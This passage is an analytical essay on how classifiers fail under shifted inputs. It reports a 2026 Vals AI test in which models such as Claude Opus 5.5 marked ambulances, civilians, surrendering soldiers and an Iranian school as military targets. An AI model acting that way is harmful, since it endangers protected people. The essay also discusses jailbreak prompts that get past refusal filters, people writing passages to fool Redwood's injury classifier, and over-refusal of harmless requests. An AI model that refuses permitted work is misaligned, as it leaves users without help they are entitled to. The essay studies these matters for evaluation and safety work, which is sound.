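The ink more than tripled the false alarms but did not make the classifier miss melanomas. One likely cause is that ink was more common around melanomas in the training pictures, like the ruler in the earlier example. The ink raised the scores of many lesions together, so many moles now scored above the unchanged threshold. Most lesions stayed in the same order, so the AUROC for ranking melanomas above moles fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. A hospital that looked only at the AUROC would have missed most of the drop in performance. The test included just 23 melanomas, too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, and no lesions other than melanomas and moles.

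The ISIC 2019 challenge, whose test images include diagnoses absent from training, covers a wider range of errors. In *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis using dermoscopy images*, Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) analysed 129 entries using balanced accuracy, which averages recall across categories so that common ones do not dominate. The best entry reached 82.0% on an older, widely used collection but only 58.8% on pictures from a hospital in Barcelona, chosen to be closer to everyday practice.

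Combalia and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the missing diagnoses and partly to other differences between the collections. The missing diagnoses are unlikely to explain most of it. If the 58.8% is an average over nine categories and the entry never recognised the unknown category, its average recall on the other eight was only about 66%. The rest of the drop must come from diseases the classifier had trained on.

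Skin tone is another difference between training and use. In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) tested three classifiers on 656 photographs of lesions from patients with a wide range of skin tones. Biopsies had confirmed every diagnosis. The AUROCs for separating malignant from benign lesions were between 0.56 and 0.67, far below those in the classifiers' original tests, and the results were worse on dark skin and for uncommon diseases. Further training on such photographs closed the gap between light and dark skin. Some of the overall drop probably has another cause. Doctors mostly biopsy lesions they find suspicious, so the benign lesions in this collection are more likely to look like cancer than those in an ordinary clinic.

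On a chest X-ray, pneumonia can resemble fluid in the lungs or a partly collapsed lung, and hospitals differ in their machines and patients. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai, a hospital in New York, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Radiologists had reported pneumonia in 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and about 1% of the NIH X-rays. The network's AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from these two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

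The higher figure is inflated because about nine in ten of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, compared with only two in ten of the X-rays without pneumonia. A program with no information about the lungs would reach an AUROC of 0.861 by ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above all the others. Networks could also identify the source of an X-ray almost perfectly, so they could have used this shortcut. The study gives an AUROC for each test site, which can't be used to tell which other lung diseases the network mistook for pneumonia.

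All four studies tested networks that are now several years old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. But the ink and the difference between hospitals are problems in the training data, so the same shortcut would still help a more capable network classify the training pictures. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are not a ready solution either. Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 of them on three kinds of medical image in 2025, and results from everyday photographs did not carry over to the medical images.

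### Military targets in drone and satellite images

Armed forces also need to distinguish categories that look alike from the air, such as soldiers and civilians, or a barracks and a school. In November 2026, Vals AI, an evaluation company in San Francisco, published *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, which tested how general-purpose models respond to requests to mark military targets. According to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, the test covered 14 models.

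For the drone images, Vals built a fictional battlefield set in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics, and saved frames from almost 200 camera positions. Most of the images were computer-generated. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of responses. In some frames it marked ambulances and medical staff, and in one scene it marked about 14 civilians. Several models marked surrendering soldiers.

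The 71% counts any response that marked at least one target, even if the model marked only a tank, so it is not an error rate. Measuring errors would require a separate count for each kind of person and vehicle, as in the rows of a confusion matrix. The individual frames show that the models can confuse soldiers with protected people, but not how often.

The satellite test comes closer to measuring an error rate because it has a known wrong answer. Vals used real images of a part of Minab, in southern Iran, where an elementary school stands beside a military compound. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that the images dated from 2024 and 2025 and that a wall had separated the school from the compound for years. One image showed a playground with children. The models had to mark military targets with points or boxes, and some requests allowed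 only three. A trial counted against a model if a box covered the school or a point fell within its outline.

NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports 32 trials for each model. The table shows results for the standard request. The percentages for Sonnet, Kimi and DeepSeek come from Albeu.

| Model | Company | Trials in which it marked the school |
|---|---|---|
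| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 of 32 (69%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 41% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 0% |

Chance can't explain the gap between 22 and 0. If the 32 trials were independent, the result for Opus 5.5 would be compatible with a true rate between about 51% and 82%, and a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. However, all the trials concern one school, so they are little evidence about how often a model would mark schools in general.

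### Recognition or refusal

A model can avoid marking the school by recognising it or by declining to mark anything. The table doesn't separate these cases, because it shows errors as a share of all requests, not just those the model answered. This matters most for OpenAI's models. In the drone test, GPT-6 Astra marked a target in only 6% of responses to the standard request and GPT-6.1 Sol in 17%. If they responded to the satellite images at the same rates, Astra marked targets in about two of its 32 trials and Sol in about five. Avoiding the school in so few answers would be weak evidence that they recognise it well.

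Vals also tested an altered request, which made OpenAI's models far more willing to mark targets in the drone test. The three models then marked the school in 9, 11 and 13 of 32 trials. They never marked it under the standard request, and this therefore seems to be due at least partly to refusal. Refusal is valuable for preventing misuse, but it would not help an analyst who needs to know which building is the school.

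Willingness to mark targets also affects the comparison between older and newer models. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of satellite responses, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Opus 4.5 therefore could not have marked the school in more than 6% of responses. Greater willingness alone would be expected to increase the number of marks on the school, even with no change in the ability to recognise a school.

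Dividing 69% by 92% suggests that Opus 5.5 marked the school in about three quarters of the responses in which it marked anything. The estimate is rough because the 92% must come from a different or larger set of trials (neither 29 nor 30 out of 32 rounds to 92%). It still suggests that the model failed to distinguish the school from the compound, or at least to keep the two apart when drawing boxes. A loose box around the whole compound could cover the school even if the model never classified that building separately. Results for points alone, or for the requests limited to three targets, would help distinguish these explanations.

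Vals links the change in Anthropic's models to the constitution, a description of how Claude should behave, that the company published in January 2026. Vals says the new version lacks the earlier one's emphasis on peacefulness. The timing fits, but the models also differ in many other ways, and the test did not include a version of Opus 5.5 trained on the old constitution. NDTV reports that an Anthropic spokesperson did not directly answer questions about the effect of the change.

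### What the companies replied, and what the test leaves out

Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said the uses in the report were "very clearly" against its rules. It said it bans users who try them and had started work on further safeguards before Vals published. A spokesperson added that the test measures Claude's image recognition rather than its competence in any real military operation, and that current systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

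OpenAI said it prohibits such uses of its public models, suspends accounts that break the rules and is developing more safeguards against misuse involving drones. Google said its models are not intended for these purposes and that it forbids their use for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. xAI and DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment. A Pentagon official said the department does not comment on external reports but remains committed to verifying intelligence.

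These replies mostly concern permission, but the marks on the school also raise a question of accuracy, which the test can only partly resolve. Vals AI states that it did not set out to measure targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of armed conflict, or how well the models would work within the US military's actual procedures. The published figures do not show how many of the military buildings each model found, so they cannot distinguish a model that marked every large roof from one that had a particular problem with schools. Vals also had no access to the versions that companies adapt for government use.

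A test on single images also leaves out the people who would use the answers. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues for evaluating the whole system, including the data, the interface, the operators and the pace at which they work. An analyst with an hour for one image might notice the playground and reject the mark, but might miss it with thousands of marks to check, especially since people tend to rely on machine suggestions. The error rate of the combined system could therefore be much lower than 69%, or close to it if people stop checking.

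### The strike on the school in Minab

US forces struck the school, Shajareh Tayyebeh, on 28 February 2026, more than eight months before Vals published its test. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports at least 157 deaths, including 120 schoolchildren. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports more than 170 deaths and cites a New York Times report that an ongoing US investigation had found the United States responsible. The causes of the strike are still disputed, and the test results cannot establish them.

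In March, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who said the compound had probably been on a target list that US analysts had compiled over decades. By their account, the analysts failed to notice new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, and missed public information about the school or did not add it to the database, so the military relied on an outdated label for the compound.

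Later reports attributed more of the failure to software. In September, according to IBTimes UK, Bloomberg blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on AI, including some personnel's overreliance on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence data and helps select targets. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report in which investigators found that the two main failures were a missed note from an analyst who had noticed changes at the site years earlier and systems that did not exchange information.

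These accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest. If an analyst fails to update a database, a program that uses it can present an old entry as a current target. The program then cannot get the answer right, however well it classifies images, because its input lacks the necessary information. Opinio Juris makes a related objection to asking only whether an AI system mistook the school for a military target.

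The sources also disagree about what Claude did in the campaign. The Decoder reports that Claude, as part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a more limited role, in which language models such as Claude scan and summarise documents. Neither these accounts nor the Vals test establishes that Claude suggested the school.

The test does bear on Albergotti's broader claim that AI would be unlikely to make this kind of error, because it can compare images over time and search public records. The models in the test had recent images in which the wall was visible, and several still marked the school. But they were not given the sources Albergotti had in mind, such as older images for comparison or a list of local institutions. He cites a Reuters report that even Iranian business listings included the school. A system with access to such listings might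 do much better, but the test provides no evidence either way.

### A classifier that should almost never miss an injury

Classifiers of harmful text also face similar categories, because a harmful passage can differ from a harmless one by a single word. In a story, for example, the description of a punch that lands may be almost the same as that of a punch that misses. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, chose this problem in 2021 to test whether training could make a classifier almost perfectly reliable. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the attempt.

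A language model wrote continuations of stories, and a classifier rejected those in which someone was injured. The threshold could be very strict because the language model could write another continuation whenever the classifier rejected a harmless one, and readers did not find the accepted ones noticeably worse. On stories like those in training, the filter reduced the share of continuations with an injury from about 2.4% to 0.003%.

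Rates this low are hard to verify. At 0.003%, a tester can expect only three failures in 100,000 accepted continuations. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 randomly chosen continuations with no injuries, and people would have to judge every one correctly.

Testing on random stories also does not show how well the classifier works on unusual ones. Redwood therefore paid people to write passages that described an injury but got past the classifier. Some used a tool that suggested which words to change. Redwood then trained the classifier on the passages that had fooled it, which made it harder to fool, though people still succeeded. The average time they took to find a new passage rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

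In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), Redwood wrote that the project had fallen well short of its aim. The extra training had not reduced failures on random stories, and some of the remaining failures were flagrant. The classifier was small by current standards, so the project does not set a limit on what later classifiers can achieve. It shows that a classifier can have a very low error rate on familiar text and still make errors that a determined person finds in minutes.

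### Harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them

A chatbot's filter cannot be as strict as Redwood's, because a user whose harmless question is rejected gets no answer. Both the share of harmful requests it lets through and the share of harmless requests it blocks therefore matter. A question about how a nerve agent affects the body shares most of its vocabulary with a question about how to produce one, but the first may come from a medical student, while the second is much more likely to be dangerous.

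Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained filters for Anthropic's models on artificial examples of permitted and forbidden text, generated from a written list of rules. They tested the filters on 10,000 artificial prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The filters reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. On a sample of real traffic, they raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points.

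The second figure is an average over real traffic, most of which no one would mistake for harmful, so it can be small even if the filters block many of the harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. If 1% of the traffic were harmless chemistry questions of this kind, and all the extra refusals fell on them, the filters would be blocking 38% of those questions. The true share could be far lower, but the average is not enough to determine it. Similarly, an overall accuracy of 95% was compatible with missing one melanoma in five.

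A successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) refused only 0.05% of real traffic and needed much less computation. It runs a lightweight first check on every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computation. This refusal rate is again an average over ordinary requests, so it is better evidence that few users notice the filter than it is of how the filter treats toxicology students.

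Testing the close cases requires harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) contains 80,000 harmless prompts that a model might wrongly refuse and a smaller set of harmful prompts. Models that refused more harmful prompts mostly refused more harmless ones too. Anthropic reports the same pattern in its own models on requests related to cyberattacks, where Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones.

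A change of threshold alone can produce this pattern, as with the moles and melanomas earlier. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow normal distributions whose means are three standard deviations apart, a threshold halfway between them misclassifies 6.7% of each group. Moving it half a standard deviation towards the harmless requests cuts missed harmful requests to 2.3% and raises wrongful refusals to 16%. Telling whether a model discriminates better or is only more cautious requires comparing both models' rates of missed harmful requests at the same rate of wrongful refusals.

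### When the model behind a safety classifier changes

A safety classifier can save computation by adding only a small last layer to the features that a language model has already computed from the text. Cunningham and colleagues use this approach for part of their first check. The layer depends on one version of the language model, because an update can change what each feature means while the layer's weights stay the same.

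In the simplest case, a classifier uses two features, one that is high for threats and one that is high for jokes. It multiplies the first by 3 and the second by −3, then adds the results to get the logit for "harmful". If an update swaps the positions of the two features, every logit changes sign. Every text then gets the opposite label with the same confidence, so a record of the classifier's confidence would show no change. The features still contain the same information, so retraining the layer would restore its accuracy.

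Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, tried to measure how sensitive such classifiers are. They took 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and trained a logistic regression, a simple two-category classifier, on features from small versions of the language model Qwen. It reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for ranking toxic comments above others. They then changed the features of the test comments without changing the classifier. In the main version, with $z$ as the features of a comment, scaled to length 1, the changed features were

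$$z' = \frac{z + \varepsilon}{\|z + \varepsilon\|}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

so each feature received independent random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$.

| | Original features | Changed features ($\sigma$ = 0.028) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Mean confidence | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Accuracy fell to 51.7%, about the same as guessing, and 72% of the wrong answers had a confidence above 80%. Changes below $\sigma$ = 0.01 did little harm. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that even a small update to the language model could disable a safety classifier without warning, and that developers should retrain the classifier whenever the model changes.

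The experiment did not include a real update, and the noise was not small. The paper describes a $\sigma$ of 0.02 as a rotation of about 1°. But independent noise in 896 features adds up to a vector of length

$$0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.60$$

Noise of that length is nearly perpendicular to the original features, which have length 1, so it turns them by about 31°. An update that moved every comment's features this far in a random direction would be drastic. Real updates also change features systematically, as in the swap example, and could do either more or less damage than random noise.

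The paper's explanation for the collapse is also incomplete. It attributes the collapse to noise that becomes about as strong as the signal separating toxic comments from others. In the normal model used above, noise as large as the gap between the two class averages would lower an AUROC of 0.85 to about 0.72, well above chance. Something else in the experiment must have contributed to the fall to 0.50, so the exact threshold at which these classifiers failed may not apply elsewhere.

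The failure was also easier to detect than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. With 2,000 test comments, random variation would shift the mean confidence by well under 1 percentage point, so a drop from 0.85 to 0.73 would be easy to notice on the day of an update. The drop would not show how bad the problem was, because someone who saw a mean confidence of 73% might assume an accuracy of about 73%, when the classifier was doing no better than chance.

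Sahoo and colleagues also report that features from an instruction-tuned model (one further trained to follow requests) separated toxic comments less clearly than features from a base model without that training. The two models had 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the tuning. Comparing base and instruction-tuned versions of a model at the same size would isolate that effect.

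Swapping two features is enough to show that an old layer can fail on a new model, so the recommendation to retrain does not depend on the disputed numbers. Retraining also need not take much work, because the comments and their labels stay the same when the language model changes. A developer can run the stored comments through the new version, measure the old layer's errors and fit a new layer to the new features. New labels are necessary only when the users' messages have also changed.

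## What must be shown before a classifier is relied on

Before relying on the skin classifier, a clinic needs to know how often it will make errors that harm the clinic's own patients. Overall accuracy does not measure this, since the classifier was 95% accurate overall but missed one melanoma in five. The clinic also has to make several decisions before testing, because they determine which cases to collect and how many.

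### The domain, the harmful confusions and the tolerable rates

The clinic should first write down which patients and kinds of lesion it will use the classifier on, with which cameras, and who will act on the answers. Engineers call this description the operational design domain. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) describes how designers of safety-critical systems define this domain, list its known hazards and keep a margin of safety around each.

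The main hazard with a classifier is that it mistakes one category for another, and the harm depends on which is mistaken for which. Calling a melanoma a mole can delay cancer treatment, while calling a mole a melanoma leads to a needless biopsy. Confusing moles with keratoses does little harm either way. Counting each direction separately, three categories allow six such errors and 29 allow 812, so the clinic has to identify the few that matter.

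Each type of error needs a tolerable rate, which is easier to judge as a number of people. If the clinic sees 200 melanomas a year, a miss rate of one in five means 40 missed cancers a year, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 means one every five years. The classifier's error rates can also be compared with those of current practice. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for medical device manufacturers, recommends comparing a diagnostic device with a clinician, a validated device or standard care on the same patients. The manufacturer should also fix the criteria for success before the study begins, so that it isn't tempted to call whatever rate the classifier achieves tolerable.

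### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a classifier makes a certain error with probability $p$. The probability that it makes no such error in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Supporting a bound of 1 in 1,000 on the error rate takes about 3,000 test cases without an error, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If errors occur, the test needs more cases to support the same bound.

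| Errors found | Upper bound | Cases for 1 in 1,000 | Cases for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 | 105,000 |

The clinic needs 3,000 melanomas to show that the classifier mistakes fewer than 1 in 1,000 melanomas for moles. To get that many, it has to collect about 30,000 lesions if one in ten is a melanoma, or about 300,000 if one in 100 is. It also needs 3,000 moles to establish the same bound on the opposite error.

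The running example has 1,000 melanomas, which is enough for a rough estimate of recall. The 95% interval around 80% extends

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.025$$

or 2.5 percentage points, either way. With 100 melanomas, it would extend 7.8 points. FDA considers an estimate without such an interval generally unacceptable as the main result.

A test that requires zero errors on exactly 3,000 cases would reject many good classifiers. A classifier with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing. A developer should therefore collect more cases and allow for a few errors.

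Bounding several error rates at once also takes more test cases than bounding one. If the clinic tests six kinds of error at 95% confidence each, the chance that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 30%. Dividing the 5% among the six keeps the total chance at or below 5%, but it raises the upper bound on each error rate, when n cases produce no errors, from about 3/n to about 4.8/n.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Ten photographs each of 300 melanomas make 3,000 photographs, but if the classifier gets all ten of a lesion right or all ten wrong, the clinic has only 300 independent cases and a bound of 1%. Testing many versions also weakens the evidence. If a developer tests 20 unrelated versions, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. For this reason, the FDA recommends hiding the test data from the people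 who develop the model and not adjusting the model in response to the results.

### Why a bound applies to one distribution only

The test cases must come from the place of use, because an error rate is an average over the inputs that occur there. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that the classifier errs on input $x$. If the correct labels stay the same and no input is more than $W$ times as common in the new setting as in the old one, then

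$$\sum_x p_{\text{new}}(x)\, r(x) \;\le\; W \sum_x p_{\text{old}}(x)\, r(x)$$

A classifier that misses every pale melanoma may still miss only 1 in 1,000 melanomas at a test hospital where 0.1% of them are pale. At a clinic where 30% are pale, pale melanomas are 300 times as common, so $W$ is 300 and the miss rate is at least 30%.

If the test hospital has no pale melanomas, $W$ is infinite and the formula gives no bound. Even if the classifier identified a million dark melanomas correctly, its miss rate for pale ones could be anything from 0% to 100%. Someone may have good reason to expect it to handle both, for example because it relies on the shape of the border, but that is an assumption that needs its own test.

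Even when test data come from the clinic where a classifier will be used, an average can hide poor performance on some groups. The FDA recommends reporting results separately by patient group, clinical site and equipment, such as the brand of camera. Each group needs enough cases for a meaningful result, though not necessarily enough for a strict bound on performance.

### Changed inputs, unknown classes and refusals

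A clinic can test the effect of some changes before they happen. If it photographs the same lesions with an old and a new camera, any difference in error rate comes from the pictures, not the patients. The FDA recommends testing for reasonably foreseeable changes in the input, in proportion to the risk. In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026), the performance of language models at extracting details from controllers' instructions fell by roughly a factor of ten when the input came through speech recognition under realistic voice conditions.

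To test the classifier on unknown classes, the clinic needs a separate set of lesions that are not melanomas, moles or keratoses. It should count how many of them get a confident label and report the results for each disease separately. If the system rejects all 100 examples of one disease, the 95% upper bound on its acceptance rate for that disease is 3%, but this is little evidence of how it will handle other diseases.

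The clinic should also fix the rule for refusing to answer before the test, because refusals can make a system look better than it is. FDA describes two hypothetical skin apps that use the same diagnostic model. One discards more pictures as low-quality and so appears more accurate, but some of those pictures may be good photographs of difficult lesions. With invented numbers for 1,000 melanomas:

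| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded | 200 | 50 |
| Answered | 800 | 950 |
| Melanomas found | 760 | 850 |
| Recall on answered pictures | 95% | 89% |
| Recall if every discarded picture counts as a miss | 76% | 85% |

The last row shows the worst case. FDA recommends calculating it along with the share of discarded pictures. The real result depends on what happens to the patients whose pictures the app discards. If a doctor sees all of them promptly, app A may well be the safer choice.

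### Monitoring after deployment

The FDA acknowledges that testing before release may not control all the risks, since patients, diseases and equipment change. It suggests that manufacturers watch for corrupted data and for changes in the patient population, the inputs and the behaviour of users.

Changes in the inputs are the easiest to see. A clinic can track the brightness of its pictures or how often the classifier assigns each label every day, without knowing any correct diagnoses. To learn whether errors have increased, though, the clinic needs confirmed diagnoses, which arrive slowly. A rise in the miss rate from 20% to 30% starts to be distinguishable from chance after about 100 confirmed melanomas. If one lesion in 100 is a melanoma, the clinic will have seen about 10,000 lesions by then.

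A clinic's ordinary records give a biased measure of a skin-lesion classifier's errors if doctors biopsy only the lesions it calls melanoma. The records will then contain its false alarms but almost none of its misses. Having dermatologists re-examine a random sample of the lesions it calls moles would reveal some of those misses.

Near misses can give warning before harm occurs, if somebody records them. Dietterich gives the example of an automated car that must stay two metres from pedestrians. If a pedestrian keeps that distance by jumping out of the way, the car logs no problem. Similarly, a doctor who overrules a classifier's wrong label of "mole" prevents the harm, but the clinic should still count the case as a classifier failure.

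A classifier must be tested again after an update, because its known error rates were measured on the old version. The US FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers changes that a manufacturer plans in advance.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

A developer often has to choose between versions of a classifier that make different kinds of error. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a missed melanoma does 100 units of harm and a needless biopsy does 1. The classifier in the running example misses 200 melanomas and calls 210 harmless lesions melanoma, for a total harm of 20,210 units. The missed melanomas are 40% of all its errors but account for 99% of the harm. Another version might miss only 50 melanomas but raise 650 false alarms. Its accuracy would be lower, at 93%, but its total harm would fall to 5,650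 units.

*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to air traffic control. The team presented the work on 24 October 2026 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, according to Voss (2026) in *AI Safety Failures Standard Metrics Miss*. The researchers gave eight language models 500 instructions from controllers and asked them to identify the type of action and its details, such as the aircraft's callsign and the altitude. Five controllers had labelled the instructions, and 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India rated how serious various errors would be.

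Those ratings became weights. Callsign, runway and altitude have a weight of 1.0, heading 0.8, a condition such as "after passing RIVER" 0.5, speed 0.4 and the name of the controller to contact 0.2. If $w_i$ is the weight of detail $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the model got it right and 0 if not, the linear and geometric scores for an action are

$$\text{linear} = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \text{geometric} = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i \ln(\varepsilon + m_i)}{\sum_i w_i}\right), \qquad \varepsilon = 10^{-5}$$

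In one example, a model names the wrong controller and gets a linear score of 0.92 and a geometric score of 0.39. In another, it changes flight level 240 to 250. The linear score is still 0.68, but the geometric score is 0.02.

Correct details contribute almost nothing to the sum of logarithms, so the geometric score is very nearly $\varepsilon$ raised to the share of the total weight carried by the details the model got wrong. For a single action, it therefore ranks answers in the same order as the linear score and only makes the differences larger. A wrong altitude also lowers the score less in a longer instruction. If the altitude carries half of the total weight, the score falls to 0.003, and if it carries a fifth, to 0.1, although the aircraft is at the wrong height in both cases. The score is therefore useful as a warning but does not measure expected harm.

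Controllers' judgments give some support to the method. On 200 answers, their acceptability ratings correlated at 0.68 with the geometric score, 0.59 with the linear score and 0.44 with an ordinary F1 score, which weights all details equally. The choice of score also affects comparisons between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini had similar F1 scores (0.634 and 0.647), but their geometric scores were 0.431 and 0.338.

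Chang and colleagues conclude that ordinary scores overestimate reliability, citing the gap between GPT-5.4's F1 of 0.737 and its geometric score of 0.541. The gap alone is weak evidence, because a harsher formula always gives lower numbers. A more informative result is that GPT-5.4, the best model without extra instructions or training, got every action and required detail right in only 44% of instructions. A small model, Qwen3-8B, reached 40% after ordinary training on such instructions and 58% after training that gave more weight to critical details.

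In a second test, models judged 1,000 pilot readbacks, in which pilots repeat an instruction to confirm it. The researchers had put errors into 700 of them. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-Plus were about equally good at telling correct readbacks from incorrect ones, at 79% and 78%. (Calling every readback incorrect would have scored 70%.) But GPT-4o-mini underestimated the danger in 46% of all cases and Qwen-Plus in only 5%. A low rate of underestimation doesn't show that a model judges danger well either. Llama-3.1-8B underestimated the danger in 3% of cases but chose the right danger level in only 24%, so most of its mistakes must have been exaggerations or unusable answers.

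Chang and colleagues caution that the results do not estimate error rates in live traffic, because the errors were artificial and equally divided among types. Each dangerous error also needs its own limit, even if a weighted score is used, because improvements on other details can raise the score while the rate of wrong altitudes stays the same.

### What the rules require

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness. The instructions must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their environment. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. The article also covers inputs that attackers design to cause mistakes, but it does not set an error rate or mention unknown classes. A provider could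 truthfully declare the skin classifier's 95% accuracy, even though that figure would not help a patient with melanoma.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, partly because the technical standards meant to show providers how to comply were late. Systems already on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

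The same regulation requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes rules on AI safety components under the EU's aviation safety law. These requirements include Article 15, but they do not set an error rate for aviation either.

FDA's recommendations are more specific about evidence, but they are a non-binding draft. They include reporting 95% intervals and justifying the sample size. The manufacturer still proposes the performance goal and must defend it on clinical grounds.

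In war, the people who plan or decide on an attack must distinguish military objectives from civilians and civilian objects. Opinio Juris quotes Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires them to do "everything feasible" to verify a target. The duty applies to each attack, so a low average error rate would not excuse a failure to check. What counts as feasible depends on the circumstances. Opinio Juris cites reports of about 5,000 targets struck in 96 hours in Iran, an average of one every 70 seconds, and warns that such a pace could lower expectations of what is feasible. An attack based on a system's answer is harder to defend if commanders knew or should have known that the system might mistake a school for a target. Published failures such as those in the Vals test could therefore become relevant to later decisions.

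| Rule | Maximum error rate | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | None; the level must be "appropriate" | Resilience to faults, inconsistencies and attacks |
| EU aviation safety law | None from the AI Act | Future rules must consider the AI Act's requirements |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Manufacturer proposes and justifies a goal | Tests of foreseeable changes; monitoring for shifts |
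| Law of war, Article 57 | None | Verification of every target, as far as feasible |

Article 15 leaves the most to the developer, who chooses both the error rate and the unfamiliar inputs to test. A single number would not suit a general law, because an error rate that is tolerable for a skin classifier may be far too high for a runway instruction. But an inspector cannot check whether a level is "appropriate" until someone has chosen a number for that use.

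### Whether this evidence can suffice in open environments

All of this evidence concerns inputs that someone thought to collect. New kinds of input keep arriving in an open environment, and researchers and regulators disagree about what this implies.

The case for confining classifiers to closed environments rests partly on experience. Dietterich describes a system that identified freshwater insects to measure the health of streams. It was about 90% accurate on 54 groups, but streams in the United States contain some 1,200 species, and the samples also included leaves and rubbish. A simple detector, with its threshold set so that the two error rates were equal, rejected 20% of the known insects and accepted 20% of the unknown ones. If half of a sample were unknown, one in five accepted specimens would certainly be mislabelled. Dietterich judged the classifier unusable until it could handle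 new classes, even though all the photographs were taken in a laboratory under controlled conditions.

Better detectors help, but they can still miss some unfamiliar objects. In experiments that Dietterich reports, networks flagged objects as unfamiliar mainly because familiar features were missing. Such a network would probably classify an elephant with wings as an ordinary elephant, because all the usual elephant features are present.

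Dietterich expects large models trained on very broad data to have features for many more objects, and he does not conclude that AI should stay out of open environments. He calls for guarantees that don't depend on the distribution of inputs, such as proof that small changes to an input cannot cause large changes in the answer. Such a proof would rule out some failures, but a classifier could meet that standard for every picture and still call an unknown disease a mole instead of withholding a label.

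The FDA is more permissive in practice. It accepts that manufacturers cannot fully control where people use their devices, and it relies on monitoring to catch what testing missed. This is reasonable when the alternative is a doctor who also sees unfamiliar diseases and makes mistakes. Requiring proof that a classifier handles every possible input would exclude classifiers that do better than current practice. But one classifier may repeat the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals before anyone has enough confirmed cases to notice.

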